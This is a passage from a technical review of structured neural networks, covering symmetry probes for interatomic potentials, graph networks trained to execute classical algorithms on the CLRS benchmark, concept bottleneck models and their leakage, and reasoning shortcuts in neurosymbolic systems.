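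The early conservative version of PET had average force errors between 13.5 and 67.7 meV/Å on six benchmarks. A change of a few meV/Å when the atoms are rotated would be small compared with these errors but would still bring the rotation score close to zero. PET-OAM-XL's overall score implies that its sum was at least about 24 for every element, so its asymmetry was probably not negligible. But a sum of 24 could come from changes of 12 meV/Å in the forces and less than 1 meV per atom in the energy, which may do little harm in many applications. Users need the raw force and energy changes to judge whether the asymmetry matters for their application.

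The geometric mean amplifies the effect. Hänseroth and Dreßler raise any probe score below 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹², so a network that fails one of fourteen probes completely can score at most 0.14 overall, even if it is perfect on the rest. If PET-OAM-XL had a perfect rotation score and its other scores stayed the same, its overall score would rise from 0.11 to 0.77.

Other chosen limits also affect the scores. One probe counts the directions in which a cluster can move with almost no change in energy. There should be six, three for shifting the whole cluster and three for turning it. No network matched the simple formula's score on this probe, and the median was 0.61. For molybdenum, the small version of MACE scored 0.368, which is e⁻¹, the penalty for a single extra or unstable direction. The probe counts every direction with less than 1% of the greatest stiffness, so an extra one might be a real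 but very soft vibration.

Numerical precision also affects the comparison. Fourteen of the networks, all from the MACE and DPA families, calculate with about 16 significant digits and have a median overall score of 0.91. The other 50 use about seven digits and have a median of 0.71. Some of this gap comes from rounding, but the study cannot separate the effect of rounding from that of architecture.

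A high score doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula, scores 0.99 because it is symmetric, smooth and consistent, but it describes most real materials poorly. The probes complement tests against DFT but cannot replace them.

### Lower test errors and a failed simulation

A fine-tuning experiment gives the clearest case for using both kinds of test. Hänseroth and Dreßler took the small version of MACE, already trained on many materials, and fine-tuned it on 572 new examples of molybdenum disulfide crystals with missing sulfur atoms. They used three methods. The first adjusted all the weights freely. The second, called LoRA, kept the original weights fixed and trained small additions to them. The third trained on part of the original data alongside the new examples.

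All three adapted networks had lower errors than the original on 200 test structures and predicted the energy barrier for a moving sulfur vacancy much better. Hänseroth and Dreßler then used each network to simulate a different crystal, made of rings of eight sulfur atoms, at 300 kelvin.

| Network | Force error on test set (eV/Å) | Overall probe score | Simulation of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
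| Original | Highest of the four | 0.91 | Completed |
| All weights adjusted | 0.055 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.88 | Completed |
| Original data included | 0.151 | 0.99 | Completed |

The network with the lowest force error heated the crystal to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and then returned invalid positions. The test set could not reveal this because its structures came from the same molybdenum disulfide simulation as the training examples.

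Built-in structure did not prevent the failure. The network still scored perfectly on rotational symmetry and on whether its forces match its energy, because MACE enforces both whatever the weights are. But neither constraint ensures that the energy is sensible far from the training data. In one probe that the network failed, one atom moves away from two fixed atoms. The part of the energy that depends on all three together should then vanish, but it did not.

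Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that the probes predicted which network would fail. The overall score did, but the evidence is only one simulation with each of four networks, and individual scores were less reliable. The LoRA network had the lowest smoothness score, 0.20, yet its simulation ran to the end. The probes take only minutes, so a sensible precaution is to run them after each stage of fine-tuning and then run a short simulation of every material the network will be used on.

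## Networks trained to carry out classical algorithms

Classical algorithms make it easier to test a network on unfamiliar inputs. Such tests are needed because a network can pass every test on data like its training examples and still fail elsewhere, as the MACE network did on a sulfur crystal. A shortest-path algorithm works on a graph of any size, so researchers can train a network on small graphs, test it on much larger ones and use the algorithm to compute the correct answers. This directly tests combinatorial generalisation, the benefit that Battaglia and colleagues expected from networks with built-in relations.

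### One Bellman–Ford update

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. Each node u stores the best distance found so far, d(u), which is 0 at the start and infinite everywhere else. In each round, every node checks whether a route through one of its neighbours is shorter:

d′(u) = min( d(u), min over neighbours v of [d(v) + c(v,u)] ),

where c(v,u) is the length of the edge from v to u. One step of message passing, with a minimum in place of the sum, is

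mᵤ = min over neighbours v of M(hᵤ, hᵥ, eᵥᵤ)

hᵤ′ = U(hᵤ, mᵤ).

The two are identical if h is the distance, e is the edge length, M adds hᵥ and eᵥᵤ, and U returns the smaller of its two inputs.

Suppose a graph has four nodes and the edges A–B (length 4), A–C (1), B–C (2), B–D (1) and C–D (5). The distances from A change as follows.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
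| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, node D can be reached through B at a distance of 4 + 1 = 5, or through C at 1 + 5 = 6, and the algorithm keeps the smaller distance, 5. Adding the two distances would give 11, which is not the length of any route. In round 3, D's distance falls because the algorithm found a shorter route to B in round 2.

The network only has to learn the small functions M and U, whereas a fully connected network that takes in the whole graph at once would have to learn the entire loop.

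### Fewer examples for an aligned network

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, turned this idea into a definition, which they call algorithmic alignment. Suppose a network has n modules, such as M and U. It aligns with a task if there are functions f₁ to fₙ that would make the network compute the correct answer when put in place of its modules, and if

n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ K,

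where C(fᵢ) is the number of examples a module needs to learn fᵢ to a given accuracy. The smaller K is, the better the alignment. Xu and colleagues proved that K examples are then enough to learn the whole task to a similar accuracy. Their proof assumes that the modules learn one after another, each with the correct intermediate results as labels.

Their experiments trained each network only on inputs and final answers, and the results fit the theory. In one task, a network had to name the colours of the two treasures furthest apart. A graph network was more than 90% accurate, while a network that processes each treasure separately and adds up the results reached only 21%. In a game based on shortest paths, only graph networks with at least four rounds of message passing did well.

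Another task from Xu and colleagues shows that the order of the input can also supply structure. A fully connected network was 9% accurate at finding the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value beforehand, the same kind of network made no errors, because it only had to subtract one number from another.

The theorem is about how many examples a network needs when the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. It does not cover larger graphs, where small errors can build up over more rounds. Suppose the learned M overestimates every sum by 1%. On a path of three edges of length 1, the final distance is 2% too long, but on a path of 100 such edges it is 72% too long. This error would bias the network towards routes with few edges. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*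 (2025) gives conditions under which a carefully trained network recovers Bellman–Ford and works on graphs outside its training distribution.

### Thirty algorithms from a textbook

Until 2022, most researchers in this field tested their networks on their own data, which made results hard to compare. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2022) uses thirty algorithms from a standard textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, including algorithms for sorting, searching, strings, geometry and graphs. Networks are trained on inputs with 16 nodes and tested on inputs with 64. In a sorting task, each number in the list is a node.

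The benchmark also supplies the intermediate states of each algorithm, called hints. Insertion sort, for example, takes the next number in the list and slots it into the sorted part on the left. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints describe these steps:

5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

The network learns to predict each of the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints, from the one before, as well as the final answer. All correct sorting algorithms give the same final answer, so only the hints distinguish insertion sort from the others.

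On new inputs with 16 nodes, ordinary message passing scored over 90% on nearly every task, but with 64 nodes its average fell to 45.0%. The best of the first networks, the pointer graph network, averaged 50.8%. It passes messages only between nodes that the inputs or hints connect, whereas the ordinary network let every node exchange messages with every other. Graph attention averaged 43.2%, hardly better than the 42.7% of a network whose nodes exchange no messages. Veličković and colleagues also found that, on every task, taking the maximum of the messages worked better than adding them up. A network can also use a maximum to find a minimum by reversing the signs.

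In these tests, the number of hints also sets how many steps the network takes. Using the network therefore requires either running the real algorithm first to count the steps or training the network to predict when to stop.

### From 51% to 97%

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, raised the average to 74.1%, partly by changing the training. Earlier networks had received the correct hints half the time during training, so they were trained too little on continuing from their own mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues made the network use its own predicted hints throughout. They also generated new examples continuously, with sizes up to 16, and replaced the evenly spaced numbers that mark each node's position with random numbers in the same order.

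Other changes built in more structure. For sorting, the output layer repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table until each adds up to 1, which pushes the answer towards a valid reordering of the list. Another change lets the network update the information on an edge from i to j through each possible intermediate node k, much like AlphaFold 2's triangle updates. This suits algorithms that find the shortest path between every pair of nodes by trying each intermediate node.

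| Type of algorithm | Pointer graph network | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 61.2 | 94.1 |
| Greedy | 75.8 | 91.2 |
| Dynamic programming | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Graphs | 60.3 | 81.4 |
| Divide and conquer | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Sorting | 15.5 | 60.4 |
| Search | 56.1 | 58.6 |
| Strings | 2.0 | 49.1 |
| Average of the eight types | 50.8 | 74.1 |

Performance was still weak on string, searching and sorting algorithms, and an older memory network had scored higher on sorting, at 71.5%. Scores exceeded 90% on only 11 of the 30 algorithms. The score was 47.8% on depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it can before turning back. Each step depends on the whole path so far, so one early mistake can make much of the answer wrong.

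The newest averages are much higher. They count each of the thirty algorithms equally, and on that measure Ibarz and colleagues scored 76.0%. In *GraphIR* (2026), a language model helped to search for a better network design, with candidates tested only on depth-first search. The resulting design averaged 89.2% over all thirty algorithms. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports 97.0% with a separate network for each algorithm and 97.2% with a single network for all of them. It lists FloydNet, another recent design, at 96.6%, or 94.8% without hints.

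Depth-first search remains difficult for some of these networks. The two general versions in *Attention at Absolute Zero* scored 73% and 80% on it, although a third version scored 100%. FloydNet scored 100% with hints and 75% without them. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out that an earlier method reached 100% on this task using extra hints that the benchmark does not provide.

These scores count parts of an answer, such as the predecessor of each node, so a high score doesn't mean that most complete answers are right. If a network had a 97% chance of being right about each of 64 nodes, and the errors were independent, 14% of its complete answers would be free of errors. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same graphs, so more of the complete answers are right than if the errors were independent.

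### Restricting the network to discrete states

An ordinary algorithm stays accurate on larger inputs because it moves between exact states, such as "visited" and "not visited". *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) makes a network use exact states too. After every step, the network replaces the list of numbers at each node with one of a small, fixed set of states, so small errors cannot carry over to the next step.

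Each node also takes its message from exactly one neighbour. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over all of them, so the right neighbour's share can shrink in larger graphs. If the right neighbour scores 5 points above the others, which all score the same, it receives 91% of the weight when there are 15 others, but only 8% when there are 1,599.

Finally, the network stores quantities such as edge lengths separately from the states and uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states make them equally important. It can change a quantity only by picking from a few ready-made operations, which can add 1 to a number, keep it, or pass it along an edge and add it to others. When finding shortest paths, the network therefore learns when to add two lengths, but the addition itself is exact.

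Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their networks on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 1,600. The table shows how the pointer graph network did on four of their six tasks. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of nodes it got right, and the second is the percentage of graphs with no errors.

| Task | 16 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 0 |
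| Shortest paths | 99.3 / 89.5 | 84.5 / 0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 96.4 / 69.9 | 66.8 / 0 |
| Depth-first search | 82.0 / 19.9 | 23.1 / 0 |

The discrete network scored 100% on both measures for all six tasks at every size. A single discrete network trained on all six tasks together did equally well.

The network's design makes it possible to prove that it works on every graph, which tests alone could not do. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and there are finitely many of each. With ten states and ten possible messages, for example, there would be only 100 combinations to check, however large the graph. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked by hand that their trained networks' transitions and rule for choosing a neighbour match the original algorithms, which guarantees correct results on graphs of any size. In 2021, Veličković and Blundell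 had written in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* that networks could not offer such guarantees even for sorting.

The guarantee applies only to a trained network that has passed the check. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova do not prove that training always finds the right transitions, and they still supply the number of steps from outside the network.

### Supervision and hand design

The perfect scores required a lot of help. The designers chose the operations on numbers and used the same states as in the hints, which gave the network the correct state of every node at every step during training. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the hints, they could not get a perfect network even for breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from the start. The best networks used their k states to label the first k distances and failed on nodes further away.

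Hints do not ensure that an ordinary network follows the algorithm either. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's standard network to sort lists of 16 numbers and read off its answer after every step, as if it had finished. After four steps, its answer was correct for 32 of 64 lists, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for every list. The network also predicted the hints poorly. It had evidently found another way to sort, which might not work on longer lists. Their training plot covers only 1,000 training iterations, a tenth of the benchmark's usual number, so the network might have followed the hints more closely with more training.

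Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a discrete network for insertion sort. It can exchange numbers only between neighbouring positions in the list, and it receives the result of each comparison instead of learning to compare. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly.

This network needed an additional training signal indicating at each step whether the number being inserted had reached its place. Without it, the network sorted no test list correctly, even at a length of 16 numbers. The comparisons already contained all the information it needed, but it did not learn to use them. A designer who moves to another algorithm may therefore have to work out new states, operations and training signals.

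The restrictions also limit what a network can do. A node takes only one message at a time, so it cannot average its neighbours in a single step. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* found that the discrete method did not carry over well to optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly in a reasonable time. For these problems, a good approximation is more useful than an exact copy of an algorithm.

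### Penalising broken rules in arithmetic

A penalty needs less hand design than a special architecture. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) tested penalties on small transformers that learn arithmetic. In one task, the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and must work out the rest. Such networks often memorise the training pairs quickly but take a very long time to get the others right, a delay known as grokking.

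Addition is commutative, meaning that x + y = y + x, but nothing in the transformer enforces this. Let p(z) be the probability that the network assigns to the answer z for x + y, and q(z) the probability it assigns to z for y + x. Hwang and Park measure the violation as

½ Σ_z (p(z) − q(z)) ln(p(z)/q(z)),

which is zero only if the two predictions agree. If p is 90% and 10% for two possible answers while q is 50% for each, the violation is about 0.44. A similar term compares (x + y) + z with x + (y + z).

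Adding these penalties to the loss consistently reduced the number of training steps needed for perfect accuracy on the remaining pairs. In one experiment without weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), the reduction was up to a hundredfold. The network without the symmetry penalties also reached perfect accuracy eventually, so the benefit there was faster training.

Hwang and Park found similar gains in two other kinds of task. In one, the network predicted the distances between nodes of a fixed graph, and the penalty used the fact that if b lies on a shortest path from a to c, the distance from a to c is the sum of the distances from a to b and from b to c. In the other, the network compared people by attributes such as age and height, and the penalty enforced transitivity (if Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cara, then Ann is older than Cara). Hwang and Park call all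 these rules symmetries. Commutativity is a symmetry in the sense used for rotations, because swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged, but the other two rules are better described as consistency conditions.

The results support the claim that such rules help a network generalise from limited data. Part of the reason is that if 2 + 3 is a training example, commutativity also gives the answer to 3 + 2, and about 30% of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. But every test used the same 113 numbers, the same graph or the same people as the training, so the study does not show that the penalties help with larger inputs, which is what the CLRS benchmark tests.

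### Language models and ordinary code

Language models can also attempt these tasks, by working through the steps in words or by writing and running a program. *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) turns the CLRS tasks into word problems and asks ChatGPT to carry out a particular algorithm, without giving it the hints. *ORION* (2026) trains transformers on exact intermediate states and includes a text version of eight CLRS tasks, again with 16 nodes for training and 64 for testing.

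The averages reported for graph networks do not show whether these networks are better at these tasks than current language models. Most of the graph networks had been trained on many examples of the algorithm, usually with hints, whereas ChatGPT received only the problem and the algorithm's name or a short description of it. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same inputs, count only completely correct answers, and include a language model that can run code.

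For clean inputs, the more important alternative to a trained network is the algorithm's own code. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that insertion sort already solves their problem exactly, and they use sorting to study how networks learn. Training with hints also requires running the original algorithm, so anyone who trains such a network already has a program that does the same job, probably much faster. If a language model writes the program, it may make a mistake or misunderstand the problem, but people can test the result. If the algorithm is short, they can also prove the program correct and then use it on inputs of any size.

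### Noisy inputs

A learned version of an algorithm could still be useful if the inputs are not in the form the algorithm needs. Veličković and Blundell proposed networks that run classical algorithms on inputs "previously considered inaccessible to them". For example, a shortest-path program needs one number for the length of each road, but a navigation service may have only incomplete and noisy traffic data.

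In the four-node graph, suppose someone estimates the length of B–C as 6 when it is really 2. Bellman–Ford runs correctly on this wrong estimate and chooses A–B–D, with length 5, over the best route, A–C–B–D, whose true length is 4. A network trained jointly to read the traffic data and find the route could use information that a single estimate leaves out, such as how uncertain the estimate is.

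There is much less evidence for this advantage than for the results on clean graphs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova cite a few applications, including one that configures computer networks, but wrote in 2024 that there were no established benchmarks for comparing methods on real problems. Their guarantee would not extend to noisy data, because a discrete network that has passed every check will still return the wrong route if another network gives it incorrect traffic estimates.

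The most important baseline for a learned algorithm here is a network that estimates the road lengths and passes them to ordinary shortest-path code. This system can also handle noisy data, and its shortest-path step is exact without training. A learned algorithm is worth the extra work only if it finds better routes than this simpler system on real data.

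## Concept bottleneck models and reasoning shortcuts

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check their discrete networks by hand because every state had a known meaning, such as "visited". Concept bottleneck models are meant to make image models checkable in a similar way. Such a model first estimates named concepts, such as "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. If the estimates correspond to their names, a doctor can see why the model reached a diagnosis and correct it.

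### From an X-ray to a diagnosis

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for deep networks. One network, g, turns an image x into concept values ĉ = g(x), and a second, f, turns those values into the answer f(ĉ). Training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the answer.

Suppose f computes the severity of arthritis in a knee as

score = 0.2 + 1.5 × narrowing + 0.8 × bone spur,

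and a score of 2 or more means severe disease. For one X-ray, g gives 0.9 for narrowing of the joint space and 0.8 for a bone spur, so the score is 0.2 + 1.35 + 0.64 = 2.19, which is severe. A radiologist then notices that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The score drops to 1.55, and the diagnosis is no longer severe. An ordinary network has no such value to change. Training it to output the concepts alongside the diagnosis doesn't help, because editing one output has no effect on another.

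Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's estimates. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts.

If λ is small, g can distort the concepts whenever that improves the answer.

They used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee error below is the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

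| Training | Knee error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee-grading task, where the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The model's ten concepts are the ones radiologists use to grade knees, so they suit the task unusually well. On the bird task, the bottleneck increased error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

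The concepts also reduced errors under one kind of distribution shift. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint and independent models each misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept models learned it against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit might not hold for other concepts or other shifts.

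### Corrections in simulation and by real people

To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept values with the recorded labels. Correcting just two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird results also improved substantially, but only after the researchers had corrected several groups of related concepts, chosen in random order. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model did best, as one would expect, because its f had learned from true concept labels.

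These simulations are optimistic. The simulated expert always notices a wrong concept and never makes a mistake, and the bird dataset gives every bird of a species the same concept labels.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails and 342 to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support, and the model was right about eight of the ten. The model used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

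| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People shown concepts did significantly better than people with no support, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the model's answer. The best groups were only three points more accurate than the model on its own. The concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people shown fixed concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

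The participants mostly edited concepts that needed it. On birds, they changed 5% of the correctly detected concepts and 33% of the wrong ones, which left two-thirds of the errors in place, unlike in Koh and colleagues' simulation. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Leaving them out raises the accuracy with editable concepts on birds from 83% to 86%, and the improvement over the 79% with the answer alone is then just statistically significant. People who edit may be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because leaving out the non-editors made no difference on emails.

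The evidence from medicine is thinner. Bogani and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which people with expertise in dermatology used a concept bottleneck model. The study had no group that worked without AI support and no group that saw only the model's answer, so it can't show whether the concepts improved anyone's decisions.

### Leakage through the concept values

The architecture guarantees that the answer depends only on the concept values, but the value for "bone spur" may contain information about things other than bone spurs. A soft value such as 0.73 can carry far more information than a hard value, which is either 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as information in the soft values that the model uses to predict the answer and that is missing from the hard values.

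Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed it by training knee models with only one concept each. Predicting severity from that concept's true label gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 from joint training with all ten concepts. Their single value had evidently become a general estimate of severity instead of describing one feature of the knee, as intended. The independently trained models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, much closer to those from the true labels.

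Leakage can also occur when g learns nothing about the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a dataset that contained neither. A second network then predicted from these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Both true labels are "no" for every image, so a network given only those labels could do no better than guess, with 50% accuracy, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

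This is possible because the probability depends on how much an image resembles a 4. A 9 might get a value of 0.03 and a 0 a value of 0.0001. Both mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn to use the difference.

In another of their experiments, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the bottleneck included only two of them. When those two are both present or both absent, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third, which is equally likely to be present or absent. A model with no information about the third concept could therefore be at most 75% accurate. Jointly trained models exceeded 90%, because the soft values for the two included concepts also carried information about the third. Someone who assumed that each value represented only the concept it was named after would wrongly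 conclude that two concepts almost determine the answer.

Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model with a small λ, and replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. This is probably because each correction erased information about severity that the model had stored in the value. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that users also can't read a leaky value of 0.8 as an 80% chance of a bone spur.

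*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak, and proposes a test similar to Margeloiu and colleagues' comparison. The test trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept values. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the model's values must contain information that the true labels lack.

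### Repairs and their cost in accuracy

Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information, but Mahinpei and colleagues showed that many binary values together can still describe an image in detail. They defined up to 100 meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random boundary an image falls on. Networks then had to tell even digits from odd ones from these concepts.

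| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A high score with a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are relevant, even if their values are hard.

Independent training is a less drastic fix. The predicted concept values still contain extra information, but f is trained on the true concept labels, so it can't learn to use that information. On the bird task, this raised the error from 19.9% with joint training to 24.0%. On the knee task, the error rose only from 0.418 to 0.435, still no worse than the ordinary network's. Koh and colleagues also tried an intermediate option on the bird task, a joint model in which f receives probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores. It misclassified 22.4% and responded better to corrections than the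 usual joint model.

Two other repairs failed in Mahinpei and colleagues' tests. The first added an unlabelled value meant to take up the missing concept, but it did so inconsistently, and the named values still leaked. The second forced the concept values to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. Concept embedding models, which use a list of numbers for each concept to improve accuracy, may leak more, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

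Some researchers dispute that designers should eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes values that reveal other concepts from values that reveal the answer itself. When the list of concepts is incomplete, preventing leakage can limit accuracy, and a leak-free model in the three-concept experiment could not exceed 75%. A hospital that only wants accurate diagnoses might accept leakage, but then it should not present the concepts as the reasons for a diagnosis. Where possible, it is better to add the missing concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the gap between soft and hard values as a sign that experts should revise the list.

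### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some systems, called neurosymbolic, replace the learned f with fixed logical rules. A neural network recognises the concepts, and the rules derive the answer from them. Because the rules are fixed, they can't learn to use stray information, and the training examples usually need labels only for the answer. But without concept labels, the network can learn concepts that don't have their intended meanings.

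Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. In their example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two concepts with each other still stops correctly, because either one is a reason to stop. If the same network were used in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, it would ignore pedestrians instead.

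| True situation | Network's concepts | Car: stop for either | Ambulance: stop for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correct | Goes, correct |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops, correct | Goes, wrong |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops, correct | Stops, wrong |
| Both | Both | Stops, correct | Stops, correct |

The car makes no mistakes, so more examples of the same kind would not correct the network. The ambulance, however, drives on towards the pedestrian. Both vehicles follow their rules exactly, but they apply them to the network's concepts rather than to what is actually on the street. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) concludes more generally that it is impossible to tell from the accuracy of a network's answers whether it has the right concepts.

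Marconato and colleagues also show how to count shortcuts. Let α be the network's mapping from each true situation s to the concepts it outputs, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an action. The mapping fits the training data if

β(α(s)) = β(s) for every situation s in the data.

In the car example, only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must recognise it correctly. The network can assign each of the other three situations to any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit perfectly, of which 26 are shortcuts and one is correct.

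### How far symmetry explains shortcuts

The swap goes unnoticed because the car's rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proposes that shortcuts in general come from symmetries in the rules. If so, designers could find many shortcuts by studying the rules before training.

In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, a preprint from August, Xu (2026) listed every combination of concept values that satisfies each rule, then looked for relabellings, such as exchanging red and blue, that keep every valid combination valid. The table gives the share of pairs of valid combinations for which no such relabelling turns one into the other.

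| Rule | Valid combinations | Pairs left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects match in colour, shape and material | 12 | 0% |
| Two of three objects match in colour and shape, and the third differs | 162 | 82.0% |
| A car with 20 yes-or-no concepts must stop and not turn | 812,250 | 99.9999% |

For the two matching objects, relabelling colours, shapes and materials can turn any valid combination into any other. With three objects, no relabelling turns a match between objects 1 and 2 into a match between objects 1 and 3. The driving rule has only one relabelling, which reverses a concept that does not affect the car's action.

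Xu's relabellings only change the values within a concept, for example from "yes" to "no", and never exchange one concept for another. Xu therefore counts the confusion of pedestrians with red lights as unexplained, even though exchanging these two concepts is a symmetry of the simple car rule. The high figure for driving shows that symmetries of Xu's kind explain almost nothing, but a broader definition might explain more.

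The unexplained share depends heavily on the definition. The earlier framework applies one relabelling to all concepts, which makes little sense when some are colours and others are shapes. Xu applied it to the two matching objects anyway by numbering the values of each concept, and the unexplained share rose from 0% to 90.9%. Which shapes counted as interchangeable then depended on their order in a configuration file.

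Xu also trained networks to read two digits when the training data gave only their sum or product. According to the theory, a product of 0 was the only one of the 49 possible results analysed that had valid combinations relabelling can't connect. All 94 shortcuts in the trained networks occurred with that product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead.

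This pattern arises because, if one digit is 0, the network can misread the other without changing the product. To get a nonzero product right after misreading a digit, it has to misread both in ways that cancel out. Xu calculated that independent misreadings, at the networks' own error rates, would produce 6.2 such cases per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed. Most of these cases may therefore be ordinary recognition errors that happened to leave the product unchanged. Designers can look for similar situations, where one concept determines the answer and the training signal provides no information about the others.

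### Comparing the remedies

Marconato and colleagues express several remedies as extra conditions on the mapping α. Applying their conditions to the 27 mappings in the car example gives the following counts.

| Added to training | Mappings that fit | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 26 |
| Reconstruction of the image from the concepts | 6 | 5 |
| Pedestrian labels on every image | 4 | 3 |
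| The ambulance's task on the same images | 4 | 3 |
| Labels for both concepts on every image | 1 | 0 |

Reconstruction needs no extra labels, but it doesn't rule out the swap, which is the most dangerous shortcut. It only forces the network to give different concepts to different situations, and the swap already does that. Pedestrian labels and the ambulance task both rule out the swap. Three shortcuts then remain, in which the network detects every pedestrian but can still be wrong about the traffic light when a pedestrian is present. Another task that depends only on the light would remove them.

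The choice between labels and tasks depends mainly on how much work each takes. People have to label each image, while a new task needs a rule and correct answers for it, which may already exist. Neither option is always available. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels. In experiments on four datasets, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even when the data were plentiful and unbiased, and they found no widely applicable remedy.

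Another approach is to make the network express its uncertainty about the concepts. A network that cannot distinguish pedestrians from red lights could respond to a pedestrian at a green light by assigning 50% probability to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only". The car would still stop with certainty, because both possibilities lead to "stop". The ambulance's software would receive a 50% chance of a pedestrian, which is enough reason to brake.

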